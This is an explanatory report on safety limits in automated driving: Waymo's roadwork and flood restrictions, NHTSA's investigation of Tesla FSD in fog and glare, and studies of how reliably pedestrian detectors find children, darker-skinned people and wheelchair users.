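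California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited this incident and the one near Burlingame when it imposed its ban. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, who referred to "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where workers and equipment are present. The department also said that the November incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, CBS News reports. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. Luck may have contributed to that record, since a car that enters a work zone at speed could hit anyone in its way. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

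### Narrowing the domain as a repair

For both floods and roadworks, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive before it had corrected the software. A company can impose a restriction within hours, as Waymo did on 20 April, and can do so before it knows why the software failed. Retraining a network or changing how a planner ranks hazards takes longer and may introduce new faults.

A restriction works only if the car or the company can tell when it applies, just as the automated truck has to recognise heavy snow. A rule against all freeways is easy to apply because freeways are on the map and do not move, but a rule against freeways with closures, or roads likely to flood, requires current information about the same conditions the cars had failed to handle. This is why Waymo's partial restrictions did not fully work. The storm in Atlanta arrived before the warnings, and three cars entered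 closed lanes on 9 November, three days after the company had tried to reduce its exposure to closures. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes the change of 6 November as a software update, while Infobae describes it as a change to the operating domain.

The complete exclusions that followed protect much better against these particular hazards, but they have greater drawbacks. Engadget points out that losing freeways changes robotaxi routes and makes some journeys longer and more expensive. It also moves driving onto city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so the total risk may not fall as much as the risk to road crews. Pausing a whole city's service before a storm leaves passengers to find another way home in bad weather, perhaps with a human driver who is no better at judging how deep the water is.

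An exclusion also leaves developers with fewer recordings of the conditions the car needs to handle better. Waymo's continued freeway tests, with trained specialists behind the wheel, will record some roadworks, but the specialists will often take over before the car finishes the manoeuvre. Waymo could record the rest by staging closures on a private track, where it could also vary the cone spacing, the lighting and the traffic in the open lane one at a time.

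## Fog and sun glare: Tesla's camera-only system, 2021–2026

Waymo can keep its taxis in the depot when a storm is forecast, but Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to private owners who drive in all weathers. The car itself therefore has to detect when fog or a low sun has spoiled its camera images. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, not an automated driving system (ADS). NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before the impact.

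### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone, a design it calls Tesla Vision. It also switched off the radar in cars that already had it. In a post reproduced in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the ratio of useful signal to noise. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks were the way to a general solution. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that Tesla's own engineers had advised against the change, warning that environmental conditions could interfere with cameras.

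Musk's point about noise has some merit. When radar and camera disagree, the software must choose between them, and a wrong choice can make the car brake for nothing or ignore a real obstacle. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a Tesla Model 3 with both sensors drove under a crossing semitrailer at 69 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's emergency braking did not activate because it required radar and camera to agree on an obstacle, and they never did. Tesla also said that the braking system was not meant for crossing traffic or high speeds.

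Radar, however, is most useful in fog and glare. By removing it, Tesla lost a direct measurement of speed and an independent check on the cameras. If radar detects a large object 80 metres ahead and the camera network does not, at least one of them is wrong, and the car has reason to slow down. Musk's comparison with human eyes does not resolve this problem, since people also crash in fog.

With the change, Tesla introduced "degradation detection", software meant to recognise when the camera images are too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, concerns conditions that the car cannot clear. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, but nothing on the car can remove fog or dust from the air.

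### Nine known crashes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins its move to cameras alone and introduces degradation detection |
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031 |
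| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |

NHTSA's investigation of FSD began with four crashes. In the fatal one, a 2021 Model Y struck a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com. By the end of its first phase, the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA closed that phase with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which concludes that the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In reviewing Tesla's responses, NHTSA also found other crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

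The perception software and its monitor may well have failed together because both depend on the cameras. If fog makes a stopped car look like a grey patch, the perception software does not detect the car, and the monitor may not flag the patch as unusual.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update it began in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. "Affected" could mean only that the warning would have come a little sooner, and the update would apparently not have changed the other six crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In its summary for the new phase, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency raises concerns about both the original and updated software.

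There may be more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A company that searched its logs for low-visibility warnings would also miss every crash in which the monitor gave no warning, and those crashes matter most here. In its July letter, NHTSA avoids this problem by also counting crashes in which a later assessment or a consumer's allegation points to poor visibility.

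Nobody has published how far FSD has driven in fog or glare, or how often human drivers crash per mile in the same conditions. The nine crashes are good evidence of a weakness in the monitor, but without those figures they cannot show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help only if Tesla could also separate out the miles driven in poor visibility.

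In a post on X that NHTSA lists in its letter, Tesla said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. But rare events improve the software only if the company can find them in its recordings and label them correctly. Tesla told NHTSA that it had trouble doing this consistently even for crashes.

The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and includes newer model years. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. According to Electrek, the agency typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, then closes the case or pushes for a recall. That timeline would end in September 2027.

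### How software can detect that its view has failed

A run-time monitor checks whether conditions still suit the system as the car drives. One method, out-of-distribution detection, tests whether an input differs from the network's training data. Developers can also check image quality, the network's confidence and the agreement between several models, and they often combine these methods.

An image check measures properties such as contrast, sharpness and the number of overexposed pixels. It is cheap and needs no examples of accidents, but an average over the whole image can hide the part that matters. In uniform fog, the contrast of an object falls with its distance d:

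share of contrast remaining = e^(−3d / V)

Here V is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 150 metres, the road surface 20 metres ahead keeps 67% of its contrast, but a stopped car at 100 metres keeps only 14%. Because the nearby road fills much of the picture, the whole image may still pass the check. Similarly, a low sun can overexpose only a small part of the image, but that part may contain the car ahead. The check can also raise false alarms, because a white lorry or a snowy field can have low contrast in clear air.

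A detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it finds, so a car it misses in fog has no score, and the scores for everything else may still be high. The developer can instead train the network to estimate how far ahead it can reliably detect objects, but this estimate also becomes less reliable on images unlike the training data.

Another method runs several networks on the same scene and treats disagreement between them as a warning. This works best when the networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same recordings often share their errors. If the image contains no trace of the stopped car, all of them may classify the road as clear. Comparing camera and radar data is a stronger check because fog affects the two sensors differently. A system with only cameras can still compare successive images. If a car 60 metres ahead disappears without changing lanes, it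 is probably still there, and the software should treat its disappearance as a sign of failing visibility. This check might have helped where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, but not where it had never detected one.

Out-of-distribution detection usually turns each image into a list of numbers and triggers an alarm if that list is too far from those of the training images. This distance doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a scene is to drive through. A carnival float in bright sunshine would trigger the alarm even if the object detector located it perfectly. Adding enough foggy recordings to the training set can stop fog from triggering the alarm without making distant cars any easier to detect.

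A developer can avoid some of these problems by training a classifier directly on examples of fog, glare and dust. NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla has done something like this. The agency asked how many such examples were in the data used for two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how often each program was right and wrong.

Such a classifier depends on people deciding which images count as degraded, and they may judge by how an image looks rather than by what the driving software can detect in it. A better method would use test cars that also carry radar or lidar. The developer could label an image as degraded whenever those sensors detected an obstacle that the camera network missed, even if the image looked clear to a person. The production car would not need the extra sensors, but the test cars would still have to drive through enough fog,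 dust and low sun.

### Why most alarms would be false

Poor visibility is rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one minute of driving in 1,000 is too degraded for the cameras, that the monitor catches 95% of those minutes, and that it gives a false alarm in 1% of clear minutes. Over 100,000 minutes:

correct alarms = 100 × 95% = 95

false alarms = 99,900 × 1% = 999

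share of alarms that are correct = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

A driver would get a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes and a correct one every 17 or 18 hours, and would soon learn to ignore them. The developer can raise the threshold, so that the monitor gives an alarm only when the evidence is stronger. The figures in the second and third rows below are invented to show the effect:

| Threshold | Degraded minutes caught | False alarms in clear minutes | Share of alarms that are correct | Degraded minutes missed per 100,000 driven |
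|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 9% | 5 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 44% | 20 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 86% | 40 |

A driver would find the high-threshold monitor much more trustworthy, yet it misses eight times as many degraded minutes as the low-threshold one. As with standing water, a developer that tuned the monitor to reduce complaints could set the threshold too high, because drivers rarely learn of a missed case unless they crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real cases.

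In 2024 Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent by changing the colour of the message from red to yellow and removing the chime. If most alerts were false, this would annoy drivers less, but it would also make correct alerts easier to miss. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and requested any tests of its effect on drivers.

Without a better camera, the developer can still raise the share of alarms that are correct by using other information about the conditions, as Waymo did with planned roadworks. On a foggy morning when one minute in ten is degraded, 91% of the low-threshold monitor's alarms would be correct if its false-alarm rate stayed the same, though mist would probably raise that rate somewhat. Glare is easier to anticipate because the software can calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's location, and compare it with the direction of travel.

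The car can respond to a doubtful alarm as it can to an object that keeps changing class, by slowing slightly and leaving a longer gap. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* explains why the car has to start early. German learner drivers are taught to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. When rain starts, that gap may immediately become too short, but the car needs time to widen it. If it drives 5 km/h slower than the car ahead, adding 25 metres takes 18 seconds.

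Fraunhofer researchers set two thresholds for a car whose driving conditions have just changed: how hard it must be able to brake if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop, and how quickly it must restore a safe gap. These thresholds determine whether an automated driving system can continue driving or must manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. A driver assistance system usually hands control to the driver instead. The handover also takes time, so there is even more reason for the car to start slowing before the change in conditions is certain.

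### Tesla's glare claim and the July letter

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which, according to NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Cameras normally process the sensor's raw readings into an image for human viewers, losing some detail in the brightest and darkest areas. A network that works from the raw readings could use this detail, so an improvement is plausible. But raw readings cannot recover what was in front of a pixel that has reached its maximum value, and they help much less in fog, which scatters the light from a distant car before it reaches the lens.

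NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind the claim and a list of the hardware and software versions that have the feature. It has also asked Tesla to assess whether photon-counting would have improved detection in each crash. Tesla's analysis of the three crashes that the monitoring update might have affected does not answer that question.

In the letter, investigators also ask Tesla how long the system took to detect an obscured stretch after it first came into view, how long it then took to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengaged. If Tesla can supply these times, investigators could tell whether the monitor was slow to detect the fog or detected it quickly but was slow to warn the driver. Slow detection might require better detection methods, while Tesla could correct a late warning by changing when the alert appears.

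Another request is for the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can list only those that someone has already tested or discovered in service. It could give a much better answer by driving towards a dummy car through measured amounts of artificial fog, dust and low-angle light, and recording when the monitor responded. Combinations are worth testing too, because a thin film of dirt on the windscreen may do little harm until the sun shines directly on it.

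NHTSA has also asked about "Radar Saves Us", a document that Tesla had already submitted. The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document could be anything from a formal safety assessment to one engineer's argument, so the supporting tests will matter more than the suggestive title.

Tesla had until 12 August to respond. A week earlier, it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September. These included the requests about photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us", driver alerts and the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. As of early December 2026, NHTSA has announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

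### Who keeps the system within its limits

Tesla responds to the danger of poor visibility by saying that the driver remains responsible. In a footnote on its website, it tells customers that FSD requires active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous". This position is stronger for fog than for many other hazards, because an attentive driver can usually notice fog without an alert.

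The driver cannot easily tell how clear the cameras' view is. Sunglasses may protect the driver from glare but not the camera, and Electrek describes condensation inside the camera housing that a driver would notice only by looking at the camera feed. A car that continues at full speed also gives the impression that it can handle the conditions. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

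Tesla and Musk have encouraged drivers to expect more. When someone on X posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla said in another post that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Musk was also asked whether a driver could text while using one version, and answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA lists 15 such examples and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Telling drivers that fog is not a problem makes it hard to rely on their judgement about it.

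The dispute over who should enforce the limits goes back to a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's earlier driver assistance system. NTSB investigators examined, among other things, the operational design domain (ODD) of such systems. In 2017 the agency recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards that limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for. By January 2020, it had rated the other five companies' responses acceptable and was still waiting for an official response from Tesla.

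Much of what happened in Williston had meanwhile happened again in the Delray Beach crash. Tesla's manual at the time said that Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic, and not for bad weather with poor visibility. But the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings, including the road where they crashed, which had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. The NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention first, then named Tesla's failure to restrict the system as a contributing factor.

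In a separate investigation, Tesla had told the NTSB that under J3016, ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. This is hard to reconcile with the standard's definition of an ODD, which also covers driver assistance. Tesla's position is more defensible if the company means that J3016 doesn't require manufacturers to enforce the ODD. But even if enforcement was voluntary, the NTSB's argument is about whether it would prevent crashes.

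The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had such safeguards. NHTSA declined, saying it would act if it identified a trend of safety defects or incidents in which a system had not performed as designed. The visibility investigation follows that approach, which avoids imposing rules on a technology that is still changing but means the regulator examines the safeguard only after people have crashed.

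Ford enforces its system's operating domain more strictly than Tesla does. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on roads that Ford has selected, a restriction that NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes as beneficial. The restriction did not prevent the two crashes in that report, because both happened on roads where Ford permitted hands-free driving. It also could not prevent hands-free driving in fog. To apply the NTSB's 2017 recommendation to visibility, a manufacturer needs either a reliable monitor or current weather information, though a weather report will not include dust blowing across one stretch of road.

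The Ford crashes also show the weakness of relying on a driver, even when a camera monitors the driver's eyes. In San Antonio, brief glances at the road could reset the distraction timer in Ford's monitor. In Philadelphia, the monitor would have let a driver use a phone held in front of the road, because it could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. In October 2026, a Tesla drove onto a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators have not confirmed that it was on.

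Disengaging the system at every sign of fog would be a poor way to enforce the limit. With the low threshold in the example above, the system would hand control to the driver unnecessarily about every 100 minutes, and a sudden handover in real glare could cause a crash. After the Ford investigation, the NTSB recommended federal guidelines that include maximum operating speeds based on a system's capabilities. In fog, the maximum speed would then depend on how far ahead the car's cameras can still detect an obstacle.

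Suppose they can detect a stopped car at 80 metres, that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond to an alert, and that the car then brakes at 7 m/s². The distance needed at speed v is:

2.5v + v² / 14

At 65 mph (29 m/s), this comes to about 133 metres, far more than the 80 available. The driver could stop in time only at about 45 mph or less. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the detection distances needed for such a calculation, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The car could also estimate its detection distance as it drives, from how far away it first detects other vehicles and loses sight of the lane markings, and slow down gradually as that distance shrinks.

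## Which pedestrians detectors miss: tests by skin tone, age and disability

Even in clear air, camera networks detect some people less reliably than others. In tests of research detectors, the largest gap is between children and adults. Differences by skin tone are much smaller and less certain, and researchers have few street images of wheelchair users to test with.

### How a fairness test works

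A fairness test measures a detector's performance separately for different groups of people. Researchers start with street images in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and label each person by group, such as child or adult. They then run the detector, which draws its own boxes. A pedestrian counts as found if one of the detector's boxes overlaps the annotators' box enough, which usually means that the area the two boxes share is at least half the total area they cover. The test's main result is the difference between the groups' miss rates.

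This difference may have nothing to do with the people themselves. Suppose a detector misses 5% of all pedestrians by day and 30% at night. If 10% of one group and 30% of another appear in night images, their miss rates are:

first group: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

second group: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%

The five-point gap comes entirely from the light. Researchers therefore compare people photographed in similar light, at similar sizes in the image and with similar parts of the body hidden. These controls help engineers find the cause of a gap, but if the second group really does walk more at night, cars with this detector will still miss its members more often.

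Labelling also introduces selection bias. Annotators cannot judge the age or skin tone of distant, blurred or half-hidden pedestrians, so researchers leave them out of the tests, although detectors are especially likely to miss them.

### Skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided people into lighter- and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, a scale for predicting how easily skin burns. They considered only people who filled at least 10,000 pixels. Annotators agreed on a skin tone for 3,513 of the 4,979 such people in the training images, and the other 29% were excluded. Some of those excluded were probably in light too poor for annotators to judge their skin tone, and skin tone might affect detection most in such light.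 The main test used separate images of 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

The study reports average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or draws boxes in the wrong place. These are the averages for eight detectors:

| Overlap required | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |

The detectors found people in both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A box that covers only 70% of a person's height passes the looser test but fails the stricter one. If a system estimated distance from the height of that box alone, it would place someone 30 metres away at 43 metres. This error would matter less in a car with lidar, which measures distance directly.

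When Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people from the data, the gap on the stricter test grew to 12.5 points, so occlusion did not explain it. At night, a detector they had trained scored higher on darker-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 of them. The full sample was also small, and the researchers calculated that one detector's score for the darker-skinned group could be wrong by 17 points. Confirming a five-point gap, they estimated, would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

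*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets and measured miss rates at an overlap of 0.5. Its skin-tone comparison used only BDD100K and relied on labels Wilson's team had collected for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, so the two studies are not fully independent.

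In the final version, the detectors missed darker-skinned people 0.44 percentage points less often than lighter-skinned people. This replaced an earlier version's finding that they missed darker-skinned people 7.52 points more often. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of the earlier gap, and the other six averaged a gap of only 0.24 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 306 of the 789 darker-skinned people (38.78%). Two different detectors are unlikely to miss exactly the same number, so the most likely explanation is an error in processing the results. In the final version's breakdown by image contrast, both detectors missed only 2% to 5% of darker-skinned people.

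Neither study found much difference at an overlap of 0.5, so the two agree better than their summaries suggest. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested a transformer, a newer type of network, on images collected for fairness research. The transformer detected darker-skinned people better than lighter-skinned people on most measures. The researchers also ran tests in a driving simulator, with controlled weather and pedestrians, and found that the effects of skin tone and body size depended on the mix of people in the scene. A gap in poor light is still possible, because all the real-world samples are smallest there.

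### Children

In Li and colleagues' study, the detectors missed 43.89% of the 591 children and 23.75% of the 19,524 adults. This gap of 20.14 percentage points is about 46 times as large as the skin-tone gap in the same study.

| | All images | Night images |
|---|---|---|
| Children missed more often than adults by | 20.1 points | 25.5 points |
| Darker-skinned people missed less often than lighter-skinned people by | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |

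By day, the age gap was 22.5 percentage points. The overall gap is smaller than both the day and night gaps because a smaller share of children than of adults appeared in night images, where detectors miss more people. The skin-tone gap at night is much less certain because the published percentages imply that only 116 darker-skinned people appeared in night images, so a difference of three points could easily be chance. Overall, the miss rate was 1.19 points higher for women than for men, and at night six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women.

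Even the most accurate detectors missed children much more often than adults. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, the top two, missed about 5% of adults but more than 26% of children. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 44% of adults and 61% of children, a smaller gap in percentage points.

To check whether the shortage of children distorted the result, the researchers removed adults at random until only a fifth were left. The gap barely changed, but this is a weak check because removing adults at random should not change their miss rate. The check also does not show how many children were in the detectors' training data. In the rain, the average age gap stayed at about 21 points, but it was no longer statistically significant for three detectors. The study suggests that rain may reduce the bias, but the tests lost significance because the sample was so small. The percentages imply that only 20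 children appeared in rainy images.

The likeliest cause of the age gap is size. Children fill smaller boxes than adults, and so do the pedestrians that detectors miss. A person of height H at distance d has a height in the image of:

h = f × H / d

If the camera's focal length f is 2,000 pixels and the detector needs a person to be 50 pixels tall, the car can detect a 1.7-metre adult from 68 metres away but a 1.2-metre child from only 48 metres. At 30 mph, the car covers the 20-metre difference in 1.5 seconds. If researchers compared only children and adults who were equally tall in the image, the gap in detection might disappear, but on the road the car would still detect the child later.

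The study may also understate the danger to children, because it included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. This excludes a child who runs out from behind a parked car, as happened in Santa Monica.

### Posture and wheelchair users

A detector can also miss someone because of how that person stands or moves. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians recorded in 31 European cities. It determined each person's posture automatically from annotated joint positions. The table gives the average results when only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.25 count.

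| Difference between pedestrians | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together, rather than bent or apart | 6.8 points |
| Seen from the side, rather than from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side, rather than from the front | 3.0 points |
| Elbows straight, rather than bent | 4.9 points |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | 21.1 points |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | 12.2 points |
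| An eye, ear or nose hidden | 4.7 points |

The researchers repeated the test with only the larger half of the pedestrians, and every difference kept the same direction, so size does not explain them. The side view is important because drivers usually see people crossing in front of a car from the side. Rarity does not explain all the gaps either. Straight elbows are three times as common in the images as bent ones, yet detectors miss people with straight elbows more often, perhaps because a raised phone or a carried bag makes a person's outline more distinctive.

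These results give some reason to suspect that detectors miss wheelchair users more often, because a wheelchair can hide part of the lower body. But a seated person's knees are bent, and bent legs made people in this study easier to detect, so settling the question would require testing detectors on wheelchair users directly.

Few datasets allow a test of how well detectors find disabled pedestrians. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a study of traffic signals that adapt to slower pedestrians, notes that two widely used video datasets have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users. Another collection has more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that it covers only indoor settings such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) introduces a dataset with nine categories of pedestrians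 with mobility aids and uses it to test seven detectors and three trackers. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, offer 467 images for testing whether software can tell a manual wheelchair from a powered one. These images are useful for designing accessible vehicles, but they do not test whether a car detects the person.

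Ordinary street recordings would have to be very large to fill this gap. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people on foot and 10% of wheelchair users. A test needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, finding 430 wheelchair users would mean labelling about 215,000 pedestrians, more than the whole posture study contains. Inviting wheelchair users to a recording session would be much quicker.

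*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, recounts a frequently told story about a woman who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. A friend of the woman, a researcher, tested a model with images of her. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on, which would have meant hitting her. Moura calls this anecdotal evidence. It shows that such a failure can happen, but a test of one unnamed model with images of one woman cannot establish how often it happens or whether any car on the road would do the same.

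Path prediction could also go wrong in this story. If a model has learned from people on foot that pedestrians usually move the way they face, it may predict that she will move away from the car's lane when she is moving into it. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023), a review of such models, found that most treat all pedestrians as behaving alike, and warned that models trained on data tend to learn an average behaviour. Measuring her velocity would correct much of the error, as it would for the scooter rider in the first example, if the tracker did not lose her.

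A car that detects a pedestrian must still decide whether to stop. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They gave the models 3,157 written descriptions of someone about to cross, varying only the description of the person. Qwen-3, a small open model, typically stopped about 70% of the time, but only 10% for a pedestrian described as "paralysed". Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time for such a pedestrian and at least 99.6% for people with any other disability. However, a camera cannot detect paralysis, and the lower rates may reflect an inference that a paralysed person would not step into the road. The test is evidence against relying on such a model's common sense, but it does not measure how existing robotaxis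 treat disabled people.

### What Cruise knew about children

In November 2023, a month after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents about its cars' safety around children. One warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children", according to InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*. In a simulation, Cruise could not rule out that a fully autonomous car would have struck a small child. Electrek reports that in a test drive, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror at 28 mph.

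The car had detected the dummy, so the collision had some cause other than the failure to detect children described in headlines. According to the documents, Cruise's software also did not distinguish children from adults, which Cruise wanted it to do so that its cars could be more careful around children. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that Cruise acknowledged trouble tracking children at the roadside in simulation.

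Cruise replied that its cars always detected children. According to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, its spokesman said that the problems had occurred in testing and simulation, that the company had made fixes, and that its cars avoid an obstruction before they classify it. Cruise also said that it had estimated one possible collision with a child every 300 million miles, that it had since improved on that rate, and that no such collision had happened on the road.

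The reply addresses the claim about detection better than the one about caution. A car can avoid every obstruction it detects and still drive too fast past a child on the pavement. The absence of collisions with children is also weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of such collisions was no higher than one in 300 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without one. Cruise must therefore have relied heavily on simulation or modelling. But according to Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023), the company's documents mentioned "low exposure to small VRUs" (vulnerable road users), which left Cruise with very few events to estimate the risk from.

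Futurism reports that Cruise judged its own cars less safe around children than the average Uber driver, and that an attempted fix made the cars worse at identifying children. Cruise's fleet no longer operates, so nobody can check the later fixes.

### From research detectors to cars on the road

Most of these studies test research detectors on single camera images, whereas a car receives many images of the same person. Suppose each image gives the detector an independent chance, with the average miss rates from Li's study. The chance of missing someone in five images in a row would be:

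adult: 0.2375⁵ ≈ 0.08%

child: 0.4389⁵ ≈ 1.6%

The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 1.5, but the child is now about 22 times as likely as the adult to go undetected, up from 1.8 times. In practice, the chances of a miss in each image are not independent, because a child in dark clothing against a dark hedge is hard to detect in every image. Developers therefore cannot work out how many people a car will miss from the miss rate for one image. A better measure is the distance at which the tracker first follows a person steadily, recorded separately for each group.

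Lidar and radar do not depend on daylight, so they should reduce gaps caused by darkness or low contrast. They probably help less with the age gap, since a smaller body also reflects fewer laser pulses. The studies apply more directly to Tesla's camera-only system than to Waymo's taxis, but even Tesla uses video and trains its networks on its own recordings. The exact miss rates are a poor guide to how often any car in service misses pedestrians. Late detection of children is more likely to occur in these cars too, because it results from children's smaller size.

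*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing someone directly in front of the car is more serious than missing someone in a distant crowd. A fairness test that counts both misses equally could exaggerate a harmless gap between groups or hide a dangerous one. A developer could test its whole system on a closed course, using dummies of adults, children and wheelchair users, and publish the distance at which the car began to respond to each.

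### Remedies with measured effects

Reweighted training makes errors on a chosen group count for more while the network learns, whereas the weights in the first section corrected a test average afterwards. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight for darker-skinned people, the score on the stricter test rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for that group and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 points to 5.1, a change within the variation between training runs. Increasing the weight to ten did not help further.

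Further training on more relevant images has a larger measured effect, but it can also widen some gaps. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general-purpose detector further on pedestrians in city streets. Hiding an ankle had raised the detector's miss rate by about 33 percentage points before this training, and raised it by 21 afterwards. But the gap in miss rate between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 3.7 points to 7.9. Developers therefore have to test every subset of pedestrians again after such training, including those they did not mean to affect.

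A higher-resolution camera would put more pixels on a distant child, which adding more children to the training data cannot do. In the example above, doubling the resolution would double the detection distances to 136 metres for an adult and 96 metres for a child. The gap would double too, but at 30 mph the car could stop comfortably for either.

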